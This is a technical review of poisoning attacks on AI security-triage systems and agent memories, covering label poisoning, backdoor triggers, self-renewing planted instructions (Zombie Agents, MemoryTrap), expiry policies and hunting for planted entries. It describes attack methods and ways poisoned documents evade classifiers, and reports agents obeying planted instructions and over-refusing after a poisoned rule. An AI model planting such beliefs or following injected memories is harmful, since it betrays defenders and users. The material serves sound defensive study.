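*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the best-documented system, AACT. Sophos, which runs a SOC for many other organisations, uses it to predict whether an analyst would include an alert in an investigation. If the predicted chance is low enough, AACT closes the alert. The predictor is a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Its training data contained 474,034 alerts from six months, of which analysts had investigated 161,886.

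The trees take rates as input, not addresses or account names. One such rate is the share of this customer's alerts in the same category that analysts investigated over the past day, seven days and 30 days. The trees also receive the same rates across all customers, and similar ones for the accounts and machines in the alert. From these, they learn how strongly past decisions predict the next one. The record of how analysts handled alerts from a particular server is kept outside the trees, in a database of counts. A false closure would therefore affect AACT's verdicts within minutes, but its effect on those rates would end after 30 days.

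Over six months AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. Sophos measures the error rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, drawn from every category. It also keeps AACT's own closures out of the training data, so the model doesn't learn from its own decisions. Most of the wrongly closed alerts came from incidents that raised other alerts, which AACT classified correctly. In two cases AACT missed the incident, and both misses resulted from analysts' wrong labels.

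Turcotte and colleagues rate deliberate poisoning as a low risk because an attacker would have to keep staging activity that analysts label benign. They think a capable attacker would more likely avoid the detectors, which is reasonable for rules that are easy to evade. But staging traffic takes little effort, and a flood of harmless alerts would lower the customer's own investigation rate for the category, the input that most influences AACT's predictions. The researchers suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts' labels and to verdicts that several analysts have reached, though only the second would help if an attacker stole a senior analyst's account.

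Sophos uses one AACT model for all its customers and adjusts it to each customer using that customer's rates. Sophos' *A needle in a stack of needles*, an article about a 2026 conference talk, describes a similar global model trained on about 1.8 million alerts. Rapid7 (2025), another security vendor, advertises a triage engine that its managed service trained on alerts from around the world.

There is little public evidence of vendors training a language model on a single customer's verdicts. The closest study, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), is a simulation. It tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled alerts from an invented company. The labels came from the simulator, so they contained no analysts' mistakes. After one round of training, the model closed 36% of attack alerts of types it hadn't seen. A second round lowered this to 13%. Reinforcement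 learning, which rewards the model for verdicts that a program can check, raised it to between 43% and 86% in six runs. A tuned model can therefore become more lenient towards new attacks even when every label is correct, which would make poisoning harder to recognise.

*CORTEX* released several thousand investigations from real SOCs, with the analysts' steps and verdicts, that could be used for such training. It left learning from analysts' feedback to future work.

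*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system that keeps what it learns as text. A language model writes a triage guide from 100 past alerts of one type. The system accepts only guides that escalate every alert that analysts had escalated, and if no guide passes, people handle the alerts. In a test on 150 later alerts per type from a real company's SOC, the guides caught every threat for three of the four types and 80.7% for the fourth. A reviewer can read the guide, and each update starts again from recent alerts, so an old false verdict drops out. But the check treats analysts' labels as correct, so if an analyst has labelled an attack benign, a guide that dismisses it scores higher. One alert type had only eight threats among its 100 alerts, so mislabelling two of them as benign would remove a quarter of the examples of what to escalate.

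### Planting beliefs through votes

Researchers have studied corrupted feedback in general-purpose models but not in security agents. In 2023 Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human preference data used in training, so that a secret phrase would make a model comply with harmful requests it normally refuses. Their attacker could tamper with that data directly.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can only send prompts and vote on replies. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with either a true sentence or a false one, such as a claim that an invented animal called a wag lives in Africa, and votes for the false sentence whenever it appears. The researchers mixed 200 such examples into 1,800 ordinary ones and used KTO to train Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights. When asked to choose between two statements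 about wags, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the target question to the coin-flip prompt.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With false facts and fake financial news, it mostly reverted to its earlier answers, and even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, it made false statements only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. The model wrote it in 60% of open-ended tasks after 200 poisoned examples, probably because it could already produce the insecure pattern and the training only had to make that pattern more likely.

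Triage seems closer to the easier cases, because a verdict is a choice among a few options and the model already answers "benign" every day. Someone with an analyst's account also wouldn't need the coin flip, since they can write the verdict themselves. When Hillel and colleagues put false answers directly into the training data, the model chose the false answer in 97% of two-option questions and repeated it in 93% of open ones.

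The training method matters a great deal. With DPO the two-option figure was only 11%, which Hillel and colleagues call comparable to KTO, although it is far below KTO's 51%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also reports limited attack success with DPO. Poisoning 10% of the preference pairs made a Pythia model express the planted opinion 30% of the time and a Qwen model 7% of the time. One explanation in the paper is that DPO only requires the preferred answer to be more likely than the rejected one, and both can still be unlikely. This protection might disappear in a triage model that has only two verdicts to choose from, because the more likely verdict wins. The 11% result in a two-option test suggests that some of the protection would remain.

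### A fixed number of poisoned examples

A few false examples can affect a model even when its training set is large. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

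The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned already trained models, which is closer to what a security vendor would do. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The models behaved normally without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the change.

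Hillel and colleagues found the same effect with votes. With roughly 100 fake-news examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. They suggest that honest feedback on other subjects can't cancel the planted belief because it doesn't contradict it.

The figure of 250 shouldn't be applied to a SOC, because it was measured for one behaviour in models trained from scratch. The experiments do usefully show that unrelated clean data gives little protection. Nothing in that clean data contradicted the trigger, whereas a SOC's data can contain honest verdicts on the same kind of alert, which do counteract bad feedback.

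### Twenty false labels among 2,000

Suppose a company tunes a triage model on 2,000 labelled alerts, and 20 of the labels are false. If the false labels are scattered over a hundred alert types, hardly any type has more than one or two, and the model learns little from them. Now suppose all 20 are on alerts for the same pattern, a remote-access program starting on a server for the first time. The alerts came from attacks, and someone using an analyst's stolen account labelled them benign.

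The result depends on how many honest "malicious" labels the same pattern has and on how the model uses the resulting estimate. If the pattern has $m$ of these labels, 20 "benign" labels and no others, the estimated chance of an attack is $m/(m+20)$. A model might give whichever verdict is more likely, or it might escalate when the chance is at least 9.1%, the threshold that fits if a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

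| Honest "malicious" labels on the pattern | Chance of attack according to the labels | Model that gives the likelier verdict | Model that escalates at 9.1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Closes | Closes |
| 2 | 9.1% | Closes | Escalates, just |
| 10 | 33% | Closes | Escalates |
| 20 | 50% | Could go either way | Escalates |
| 40 | 67% | Escalates | Escalates |

A company with 100 times as many alerts in the same proportions would have 200 honest labels where the small one has two, so the same 20 false labels would leave the estimate at 91%. A small customer is therefore easier to poison, even though unrelated alerts don't protect customers of any size. Pooling customers' data adds honest labels, but it also lets one customer's false labels affect the others.

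Methods that need fewer labels could make bad feedback more harmful, because each false label counts for more when there are fewer honest ones. Ndichu and colleagues list a 2022 simulation by Kim and Dán that tripled the value of each label by asking analysts only about the alerts that mattered most to the decision.

The table assumes that the model treats all the remote-access alerts as one pattern. But the 20 false labels all mention the same program name, and a language model could learn to dismiss only that program. The name would then work like a trigger phrase, and forty honest labels on other programs would offer little protection.

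Testing could easily miss this. If the company randomly sets aside 500 of the 2,000 alerts for testing, about five of the false labels will be among them. A model that correctly calls those five alerts attacks loses a percentage point of measured accuracy, while the poisoned model's wrong answers are scored as correct. Rechecking the 500 labels by hand would put the accurate model a point ahead instead, but for a model that is 95% accurate, a one-point difference on 500 alerts is about the size of random error.

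### Getting the belief out of the weights

The most certain remedy is to restore a version of the model from before the first false label. This works only if the vendor kept old versions and knows when the poisoning began, and it also discards everything the model correctly learned since. LoRA, the method Canale and Hillel and colleagues used to tune their models, makes restoring the model easier. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which the owner can detach. If each customer has its own set, detaching it removes everything the model learned from that customer's cases, true or false.

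Retraining without the suspect labels keeps what the model learned from the correct ones. This is quick for models like AACT, which takes about 26 minutes to retrain fully. Sophos also benefits from the delay before each training run, because customers report most wrong labels in that time. How well retraining works depends on finding the false labels, which is hard when they resemble ordinary mistakes. Suppose the remote-access pattern has four correct "malicious" labels alongside the 20 false ones. Removing 15 of the false labels leaves five, so a model that gives the likelier verdict would still close the alert. Removing or rechecking every label on the pattern would be safer.

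Even thorough filtering may not be enough, since *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive defences applied to the training data. The attacker in that paper altered a set of 52,000 instruction examples to make models favour a chosen target. The result may not apply to triage, because someone corrupting dispositions controls mostly verdicts and short notes, which leave less room to hide an influence.

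A team could also keep the poisoned model and train it further on clean data. Souly and colleagues did this for at least 1,700 steps with a model that had learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), later instruction training left about 40% of the planted effect in a model with 65 million weights and less than 15% in models about 10 to 20 times larger. Correcting the 20 labels and training on them again should work faster than adding unrelated alerts, but neither study tested clean examples that contradicted the poison.

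Unlearning tries to change a trained model's weights so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain examples, without repeating the training. It is most attractive for very large models, which are expensive to retrain. It saves little for a model tuned on 2,000 alerts, and the clearest way to check whether it worked is to retrain the model without those examples and compare the two.

Whichever method the team chooses, the next training run could teach the model the same belief again if it includes verdicts the poisoned model gave in the meantime, much as old closures can bring back a deleted rule. Excluding automatic closures from the training data, as Sophos does, prevents this unless an analyst has approved a wrong verdict with one click.

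The team then needs to test the repaired model on the pattern itself, with several program names and both harmful and harmless versions. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) studies a related audit, in which an attacker has added poisoned examples for only one of the many tasks a model learned. A SOC that already suspects the remote-access alerts can start its tests there. Otherwise, it would have to test every pattern that matters, because it has no list of what the model learned.

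## How long do poisoned memories last, and what does expiry change?

A false belief in a model's weights lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model. A belief stored as text can carry an expiry date, so a team can decide in advance when the agent stops relying on it. The date's usefulness depends on how long the entry stays stored, how long searches still return it, and how long it changes verdicts.

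A false note that an outsider's address belongs to an approved scanner might stay in the database for three years. Searches might stop returning it after six months, once dozens of newer notes mention scanners. It might stop changing verdicts even earlier, if an update makes the agent check the company's own scanner list first. Its effect can also outlast the note itself, through the cases the agent closed because of it.

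### How long the effects lasted in experiments

*MemoryDojo* followed general-purpose agents through chains of up to 60 tasks after a single poisoned tool result. In four of the five memory systems, the planted instruction influenced a smaller share of tasks after more than 30 sessions than in the first ten. In the fifth, Letta, the share stayed at about 15%, and searches still returned the instruction in more than half of the later sessions. This is probably because Letta supplies a small core of memory in every session.

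That lasting influence disappeared when Letta's memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, and the share of later tasks that retrieved the instruction fell from 56% to 8%. The researchers suggest that existing memories affect what Letta promotes to its core memory. If security agents behave similarly, the riskiest time may be the first weeks after a company installs one, when the agent has few other memories.

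The benchmark measures time in sessions, though, and a security agent that handles 500 alerts a day, one per session, would get through 60 sessions in about three hours. The results are therefore weak evidence of what happens after months.

In their test of a defence that learns security rules, Noor and Jiang never saw the over-broad rule deleted, but the agent refused fewer legitimate requests as harmless episodes accumulated. Its success rate recovered to roughly 60–65%, though it still struggled with requests to add several people at once. Some of that recovery could be noise, because the success rate right after poisoning varied between 36% and 52%.

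People notice when a rule makes an agent refuse their requests. A rule that wrongly dismisses alerts causes no complaints, so it could easily last longer.

### Instructions that renew themselves

Some memories forget by design. A sliding-window memory keeps only the most recent text:

$$M_{j+1} = \text{Truncate}(M_j \oplus C_j,\ L)$$

Here $M_j$ is the memory before session $j$, $C_j$ is the text of that session, $\oplus$ denotes concatenation, and $L$ is the maximum length. When the combined text exceeds $L$, the system cuts the oldest text, so an ordinary planted instruction disappears once enough new text has been added.

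Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, kept a planted instruction from expiring in general-purpose web agents running on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The instruction tells the agent to reread the attacker's web page before doing anything else, and each rereading puts a fresh copy at the recent end of the window. The instruction lasted through about 20 unrelated tasks, while ordinary injections dropped out completely.

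The second memory design they tested never cuts old text and retrieves only the closest matches from a database of 3,000 entries. A planted entry about shopping might never come up during a flight booking, so the attack wraps the instruction in varied sentences that resemble many kinds of request. After 300 rounds of tasks that led the agent to the attacker's page, the database held about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent then retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 came from the attacker, compared with about four if retrieval had been random.

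*When Agents Remember Too Much* criticises this result because it depends on the agent storing the same payload hundreds of times, which the paper argues simple deduplication would prevent. That is a strong objection to the database attack, although software that merges only identical entries might miss copies wrapped in different sentences. The sliding-window attack doesn't need hundreds of copies, but it needs the attacker's page to stay online and leaves a trail of repeated requests to one address.

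Condensing also removed much of the poison. The attack succeeded in about 77% of later tasks when the agent stored raw history, about 12% when it stored its own reflections and 3% to 15% when it stored refined lessons. Yang and colleagues don't accept condensing as a defence, because an agent that obeys an attacker in even a few tasks out of 100 is still compromised.

A security agent has less reason to keep returning to a web page, but it reads every new alert. An attacker could still renew a poisoned memory by resending the traffic that contained the claim, because the agent might save the claim again under a new date.

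### Expiry dates in security products

In Microsoft's email filter, Defender for Office 365, allow entries override the filter's verdict on a sender, domain, file or web address. These entries used to expire after about 30 days, and the filter then blocked the same legitimate emails again. In 2022 Microsoft began extending entries by 30 days at a time, to a maximum of 90 days from creation, if the filter hadn't yet learned that the item was good.

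By August 2024 customers could choose a different rule, according to SehrishKhan (2024), in *Automate Tenant Allow/Block List entries*, a post on Microsoft's blog. Under this rule, an entry is removed 45 days after its last use, meaning the last time the filter classified the item as malicious and the entry overrode that classification. In the post's example, an administrator creates an entry on 1 July and the filter classifies the item as malicious until 29 July. From 30 July the filter classifies it as clean, so the entry is removed on 12 September.

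Sentinel, Microsoft's product for collecting logs and incidents, is stricter. An analyst can create an exception that closes matching incidents automatically, but it expires after 24 hours by default, which Microsoft says reduces the chance of missing an attack. Short-lived exceptions suit planned events. Microsoft's examples include a penetration test with five days left, after which the rule expires, and maintenance work, which causes alerts that would be real incidents at any other time.

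| Stored entry | Documented life | Date of documentation | What makes it last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow entry in Defender for Office 365 | 45 days after the filter last judged the item malicious | December 2025 | The filter keeps judging the item malicious |
| Allow entry for a spoofed sender, same product | No expiry | December 2025 | Nothing needed |
| Sentinel exception | 24 hours by default | November 2024 | The analyst picks a later date |
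| Suppression rule in Defender for Cloud | Every rule has an expiry date | October 2021 | Someone edits the date, or a script does |
| Lesson in Microsoft's triage agent | No stated expiry | 2026 | Nothing needed; an administrator has to reject it |
| Closed case in Elastic's workflow | 30 days in the lookup | 2026 | A new closure of the same kind |

These figures can change without much notice. An unofficial copy of Microsoft's page from April 2026 gives 30 days for the first row instead of 45. Microsoft says administrators can also set allow entries for senders to last one day, seven days or until a chosen date.

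An expiry date doesn't guarantee that anyone reconsiders the entry. *Automatically Extend Multiple Suppression Rules on Security Alerts* (BojanMagusic1, 2021) presents a tool that extends the expiry dates of all an organisation's enabled suppression rules in Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's product for protecting cloud systems. The tool prevents many suppressed alerts from returning at once, but it would also extend any planted rule.

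### What each policy costs the attacker

Under a fixed lifetime, an entry expires a set number of days after someone creates it, and the attacker has to plant it again to keep it. If the scanner note dates from 1 March, a 30-day lifetime removes it before the attack in May, while a 90-day lifetime keeps it until 30 May. Suppose the attacker has a 5% chance of getting caught at each planting and wants the note to last a year. A permanent note needs one planting, so the total risk is 5%. A 90-day lifetime requires five plantings and raises the risk to 23%, and a 30-day lifetime requires 13 and raises it to 49%.

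Renewing an entry whenever the agent uses it seems sensible, since it keeps the entries that save work and drops those that don't. But an attacker can produce uses on purpose. Suppose an entry has a lifetime of $L$ days, and honest activity uses it at random moments, on average $\lambda$ times a day. The entry survives until the first gap of $L$ days between uses, which takes on average

$$E[T] = \frac{e^{\lambda L} - 1}{\lambda}$$

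If each use renews an entry's 90-day lifetime, a legitimate entry used every 80 days on average lasts about 166 days before a long gap removes it. An attacker who triggers a false entry exactly once every 80 days can keep it indefinitely with four or five alerts a year. These alerts are also less risky than planting a new entry, because the agent consults the false entry and closes the alert, which renews the entry. Under a fixed lifetime, the attacker has to convince the agent or an analyst again after each expiry.

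The email filter's definition of use makes this worse. An allow entry for an honest sender stops counting as used once the filter starts classifying the sender as harmless. An entry for an attacker's domain counts as used each time the filter correctly classifies a message as malicious but lets it through because of the entry. One such message every 45 days would keep the entry from expiring, whereas the 2022 rule would have ended it after 90 days. SehrishKhan describes no such cap. A reader's question under SehrishKhan's post describes the opposite case, in which the filter classifies a sender's mail as malicious on 1 August and the sender next writes on 1 October. The entry would have expired by mid-September, so the October email would go to junk.

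The attacker's gains are limited. Microsoft says an allow entry skips only the checks that concern the allowed item, so the filter can still stop a message from an allowed sender if it contains a malicious link that isn't allowed. Block entries also override allow entries. If the filter rates an email as malware or high-confidence phishing, an administrator can create the allow entry only by submitting the email to Microsoft and stating that they have confirmed it is clean.

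A team could make renewal safer by keeping a maximum age, as Microsoft did in 2022, and renewing an entry only after someone confirms it from another source. The scanner note didn't become more likely to be true when the agent relied on it yesterday.

Revalidation means checking whether a stored entry is still true and still needed. A team can tie it to events instead of dates, such as a domain changing owners, a tool getting a new version or an employee changing jobs. This suits entries that were true when written. For example, a named employee's permission to run certutil.exe should come up for review the day that employee changes departments. Entries about facts that never change would add no work.

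Event-based checks are weaker against a deliberate lie. The contractor never owned the attacker's address, so no later change of ownership would prompt a check. To catch the lie, the team would have to require each entry to point to an official record, such as the contractor's list of scanning addresses, and reject the note at the start because the address isn't on it. Event-based checks can also pile up. A tool that updates every week would cause 52 of them a year, which is manageable only if software can compare the entry with an accurate inventory.

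When entries are permanent, removing the bad ones depends on how well people carry out periodic reviews. Hardly anyone reviews Sigma's exclusions, for instance, and an estimated 87% of them last at least three years.

### Thirty new entries a week

Suppose a team's agents and analysts together save 30 entries a week, and checking each one properly takes five minutes. Without expiry, the team has 1,560 entries after a year and 4,680 after three. Reviewing all 4,680 once would take 390 hours.

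With a 90-day life and no renewals, about 386 entries are in force at any time. Thirty expire each week, and checking those takes two and a half hours. But many entries are still true and useful when they expire. If the team renews a share $r$ of them each time, the number that expires each week settles at

$$W = \frac{30}{1 - r}$$

so renewing 80% eventually means 150 checks a week. The table shows the position after three years.

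| Policy | Entries in force | Review time per week |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry, no review | 4,680 | None |
| No expiry, each entry checked once a year | 4,680, if the team removes none | 7.5 hours |
| No expiry, each entry checked every quarter | 4,680, if the team removes none | 30 hours |
| 90-day life, none renewed | About 390 | 2.5 hours |
| 90-day life, half renewed | About 770 | 5 hours |
| 90-day life, 80% renewed | About 1,800 | 12 hours |

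Expiry thus limits the workload mainly because most entries lapse. If the team renewed everything, 90-day expiry would amount to a quarterly review of a list that keeps growing. A team with five hours a week for reviews would have to let at least half of its entries lapse at each expiry, or save fewer in the first place. An agent that writes its own entries could easily exceed 30 a week.

### Copies with different dates

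A false belief rarely stays in one store. The scanner claim might be stored as a note in the agent's memory, a closed case, a lesson, a Sentinel exception and an exclusion in a detection rule. The Sentinel exception could be gone the next day and the closed case could leave Elastic's lookup after 30 days, while the rule exclusion remains for years. The attacker benefits until the last copy is gone, and a surviving copy can recreate the others.

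*MemoryDojo* measured how often this copying happens inside a single memory system. It distinguishes persistence, where a session retrieves an entry from the original poisoned session, from propagation, where a session retrieves an entry that a later session wrote or altered. The benchmark doesn't save retrieved memories again, so the poison spreads only through what the agent says and does after retrieving it. In A-MEM, 40% of the sessions that retrieved the poison retrieved at least one such copy, rising to 63% after a stronger model improved the attacker's wording. Deleting the original entry would not have removed those copies.

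Copies would be less of a problem if they inherited an expiry date from their sources. A note that an agent condenses from three closed cases could expire when the oldest of the three does, unless someone checks the note separately. An exclusion based on one closed case could expire with that case. This would work only if each entry recorded what it came from. For example, the published format of Dropzone AI's entries records only the type of source.

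### When the old false alarms return

An entry that expires too early brings back a false alarm the team had already dealt with. In *Avoid the Expiration Date of Allow entries in the tenant allow/block lists*, an April 2025 question on Microsoft's support forum, an administrator describes having to release DocuSign emails from quarantine and create an allow entry for the service's domain. Every 45 days the emails stopped arriving and the administrator had to start again. A volunteer moderator replied that the filter was supposed to learn from those 45 days and suggested opening a support ticket if it didn't.

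By the third or fourth time, few people would still investigate before renewing the entry. Some administrators welcome the interruption, and Practical 365's *Combination of Azure Automation, SharePoint Online, and Exchange Online* calls a 90-day limit on blocked senders partly a good idea because it forces them to review why each block exists. But a reminder doesn't ensure a careful review. If a hurried reviewer catches a false entry one time in ten, the entry has a 66% chance of surviving four renewals, which take about a year with a 90-day expiry. If a careful reviewer catches it half the time, the chance is 6%. A hurried renewal also makes the entry look more credible, because it now has a recent date and a real analyst's name.

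Staggering expiry dates would help, since reviewers take more care over six entries a day than over 400 on the first of the month. A team could also keep an expired entry as a hint that can't justify closing an alert by itself. If the note about the nightly backup expired, the agent would investigate the next alert from scratch and look for the job in the backup schedule. At AIDA's cost of $0.11 per alert, doing this every night would come to about $3.30 a month, and no analyst would see the alert unless the job was missing from the schedule. If the agent can't read the schedule, the alert goes back to a person, who may well renew the entry without checking the schedule.

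## How can defenders find bad entries that are already stored?

Expiry eventually removes a false entry, but a team that has just discovered an intrusion can't wait for that. It has to work out which stored entries helped the intruder, and how well it can do this depends on what its systems recorded beforehand.

| Record | What a hunter can do with it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The content the entry came from | Check whether an outsider made the claim | "Approved scanner" reads the same whether the contractor or the attacker said so |
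| Writer (the agent, an analyst's account or a bulk import) | Pull up everything a stolen account saved | The team has to review everyone's entries |
| Approver | Ask that person what they checked | Nobody can tell an approved entry from an automatic one |
| Time of creation and of each edit | Compare it with the dates of an intrusion | An attacker can edit an old, trusted entry without anyone noticing |
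| Alerts in which the agent retrieved the entry | Reopen the right cases | The team has to re-examine every alert since the entry appeared |

An entry can easily lose its record of origin. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, tested FIDES, a defence that labels data by how far an agent should trust it, on general-purpose agents that write company reports. FIDES kept its labels only until the session ended, so a planted document had no label when a later session retrieved it. The attack succeeded in all 101 tests where the document could do harm. When the researchers stored a label in the database beside the document, the label survived in all 110 tests. They acknowledge that an agent's summary of an outside document still gets an internal label. The note about the approved scanner is one such summary.

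### What Microsoft logs

In June 2026 Microsoft described how it logs memory changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its general office assistant. When Copilot updates a memory, the organisation's audit log records the change in a field called MemoryUpdated. SOC analysts can search for this field in Defender and Sentinel and combine it with other data. They could, for instance, list the memory changes that came soon after a user opened a document from outside the organisation.

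Microsoft says "the goal" is full tracing from the content Copilot read, to what it remembered, to how the memory affected later interactions. The account describes a record of the memory change but not of the later answers that drew on the memory, so an analyst who finds a bad entry gets no list of answers to recheck. It also doesn't mention approvers, and it covers only Copilot, not the Security Alert Triage Agent, whose feedback page separately records who submitted each lesson and why.

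To find where a memory came from, an analyst could check Copilot's general audit records. According to Microsoft, these list the user, the time, the files or emails that Copilot accessed, and the plugins and agents involved. The audit system keeps them for 180 days by default, so the record of a false note saved on 1 March would disappear at the end of August. A team that discovers the intrusion in September might have only the note itself.

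The records can also be incomplete. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says that Microsoft's audit log deliberately omits the text of prompts, which analysts have to collect through eDiscovery, a tool for legal searches. However, a Microsoft blog post lists prompt content among the logged fields, so a team should check what its own log contains. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports a gap, since fixed, in the records of files that Copilot had used. According to Microsoft documentation from late 2024, Security Copilot, the product that the triage agent belongs to, sends audit data to Purview only if a Security Administrator accepts that option, so a team that declined could discover that the logs were missing only when it needed them.

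### Links that tell an assistant what to remember

Companies are already trying to plant memories in general assistants to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Over 60 days, its researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies meant to influence an assistant's memory. The links were often behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

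All 31 were legitimate businesses, including one security vendor. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

Its method for finding these attempts is a keyword search. One query searches emails for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted", "future" or "cite". A second does the same for Teams messages, and a third lists the users who clicked. The queries cover a week by default and 30 days at most. They detect only the delivery of an instruction, so after a hit someone still has to check the assistant's saved memories to see whether it stored anything. They also miss memories that arrived by another route, such as a hidden instruction in a document.

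### MemoryTrap and the settings around a memory

MemoryTrap is a demonstrated attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so it too concerns a general-purpose tool and not a security agent. As Cisco describes it, the user asks Claude Code to set up a project from an untrusted source, and the assistant offers to install the packages it needs. Once the user agrees, a script inside a package runs during installation and overwrites the assistant's memory files for every project. At the time, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, where the model treated them as high-authority instructions.

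Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and the assistant did so each time. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to store a secret key, the assistant recommended putting it directly in the source code and gave no warning.

The script also changed Claude Code's global settings to add the attacker's text to every prompt, and edited the user's start-up file to turn memory back on at each launch, even if the user had switched it off. A hunter who cleaned only the memory files would have left both changes in place. A SOC team should likewise compare the agent's configuration with the last approved version before examining individual entries.

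Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user and any scripts running as that user, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that a poisoned memory can pass to other users and to subagents, and becomes very hard to trace once it has mixed with trusted data. In its own write-up, Cisco shows a poisoned memory persisting across one user's projects, sessions and reboots, and mentions teammates only as people who might be affected.

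### Why a search for commands misses false facts

Microsoft's keywords work on links because a request to summarise a web page has no obvious reason to mention memory. In a memory store, the same words are ordinary. Analysts legitimately write entries such as "always escalate logins from the payroll server" or "treat the backup provider as trusted". A search for commanding language returns all of these entries but misses the scanner note, which gives no command.

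Suppose a store of 600 entries contains 150 honest preferences and instructions and five planted entries, four of them worded as plain facts. A perfect search for commands would return 151 entries, only one of them planted, and would miss the other four planted entries.

Ahad and colleagues measured how much wording affects whether classifiers detect poisoned documents. Their attacker uploads a document that looks like company policy and cites real regulations, and agents that retrieve it start including customers' or patients' identity numbers in reports where they don't belong. Two safety classifiers, including one trained to recognise memory poisoning, flagged none of the 70 documents. When the researchers reduced five of the documents to bare commands, these two classifiers each flagged one, and a third classifier flagged four.

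*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for agents' memory operations, found a similar pattern when it compared seven ways of cleaning a poisoned store. Content detectors scored 0.036 on its recovery measure, about the same as doing nothing, because they look for injected commands and leaked secrets. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Deletion by source works only if the store has recorded each entry's source correctly, and a lesson saved from an analyst's stolen account would count as trusted until the team discovered the theft.

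### The order of a hunt

A hunt that doesn't rely on wording could go through six steps:

1. List every store. This includes the agent's notes, lessons and indexed cases, the exclusions and allowlists in other tools, and the agent's settings. A model trained on closed cases has no entries to list, so the team has to test it separately.
2. Rank the entries by breadth and consequence. Breadth is how many machines, accounts or addresses an entry covers, and consequence is how bad the worst alert it could dismiss would be. For exclusions, the ranking by breadth and ease of matching gives a start.
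3. Compare creation and edit times with confirmed intrusions. The most suspicious entries date from the intrusion or the weeks before it.
4. Trace each remaining entry to its source and look for a second source that the attacker couldn't have written, such as a contract, the asset inventory or the contractor's own list of addresses.
5. Rerun the alerts that the entry influenced, with and without it.
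6. Reopen the cases in which the verdict changed, and check what those cases taught the agent afterwards, since copies of a false belief can outlive the original.

Breadth alone would be a poor guide in the second step, because the scanner note covers only one address and would rank near the bottom. Ahad and colleagues propose a monitor with the same weakness. It flags documents that come up in response to very different questions, and it perfectly separated 18 planted documents from eight harmless ones. But those planted documents had to reach three agents with different tasks, whereas a false fact about one address only has to come up when that address appears. The published scores also run up to 1.54, although the paper's formula can't exceed 1.5 for three questions, so the software probably calculated something slightly different.

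### Removing entries to find the cause

For the fifth step, Ahad and colleagues developed Counterfactual Composition Testing. It begins with harm that someone has already noticed, and asks which entry the harm depends on:

1. Run the agents three times with the full memory. Continue only if the harm appears in at least two runs.
2. Sort the entries by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the most frequently retrieved entry and run the agents three times again.
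4. If the harm no longer appears in most of these runs, name that entry as the cause. Otherwise put it back and remove the next one.

The test covered 25 attack scenarios. In one, the harm didn't reappear in a rerun, so there was nothing to explain. The test found the planted document in 21 of the other 24, or 87.5%. In the three failures, one model kept adding patient numbers after the document was removed, because it had picked up the habit from medical vocabulary in its accumulated reports. A security agent could likewise keep acting on a false belief after the planted entry is removed if its own closed cases repeat that belief.

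With only 24 scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 96%. The figure may also be optimistic for a new system, because the researchers needed six rounds to meet the criteria they had set, adding repeat runs and swapping one test document along the way. The test raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. If those scenarios contained no violation, the test would have stopped at its first step each time, so the result would be little evidence of whether it flags the wrong entry when there is real harm.

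Ordinary forensics did far worse. The researchers tested three methods for diagnosing agent failures on the logs of 64 failures known to come from planted documents. One method attributed the failure to the model in all 64 cases, and another did so in half. A tool that checks the content of stored documents identified none of the 25 attacks, because the documents read like legitimate policy. A company that trusted such results would retrain the model and leave the document in place, and the harm would recur.

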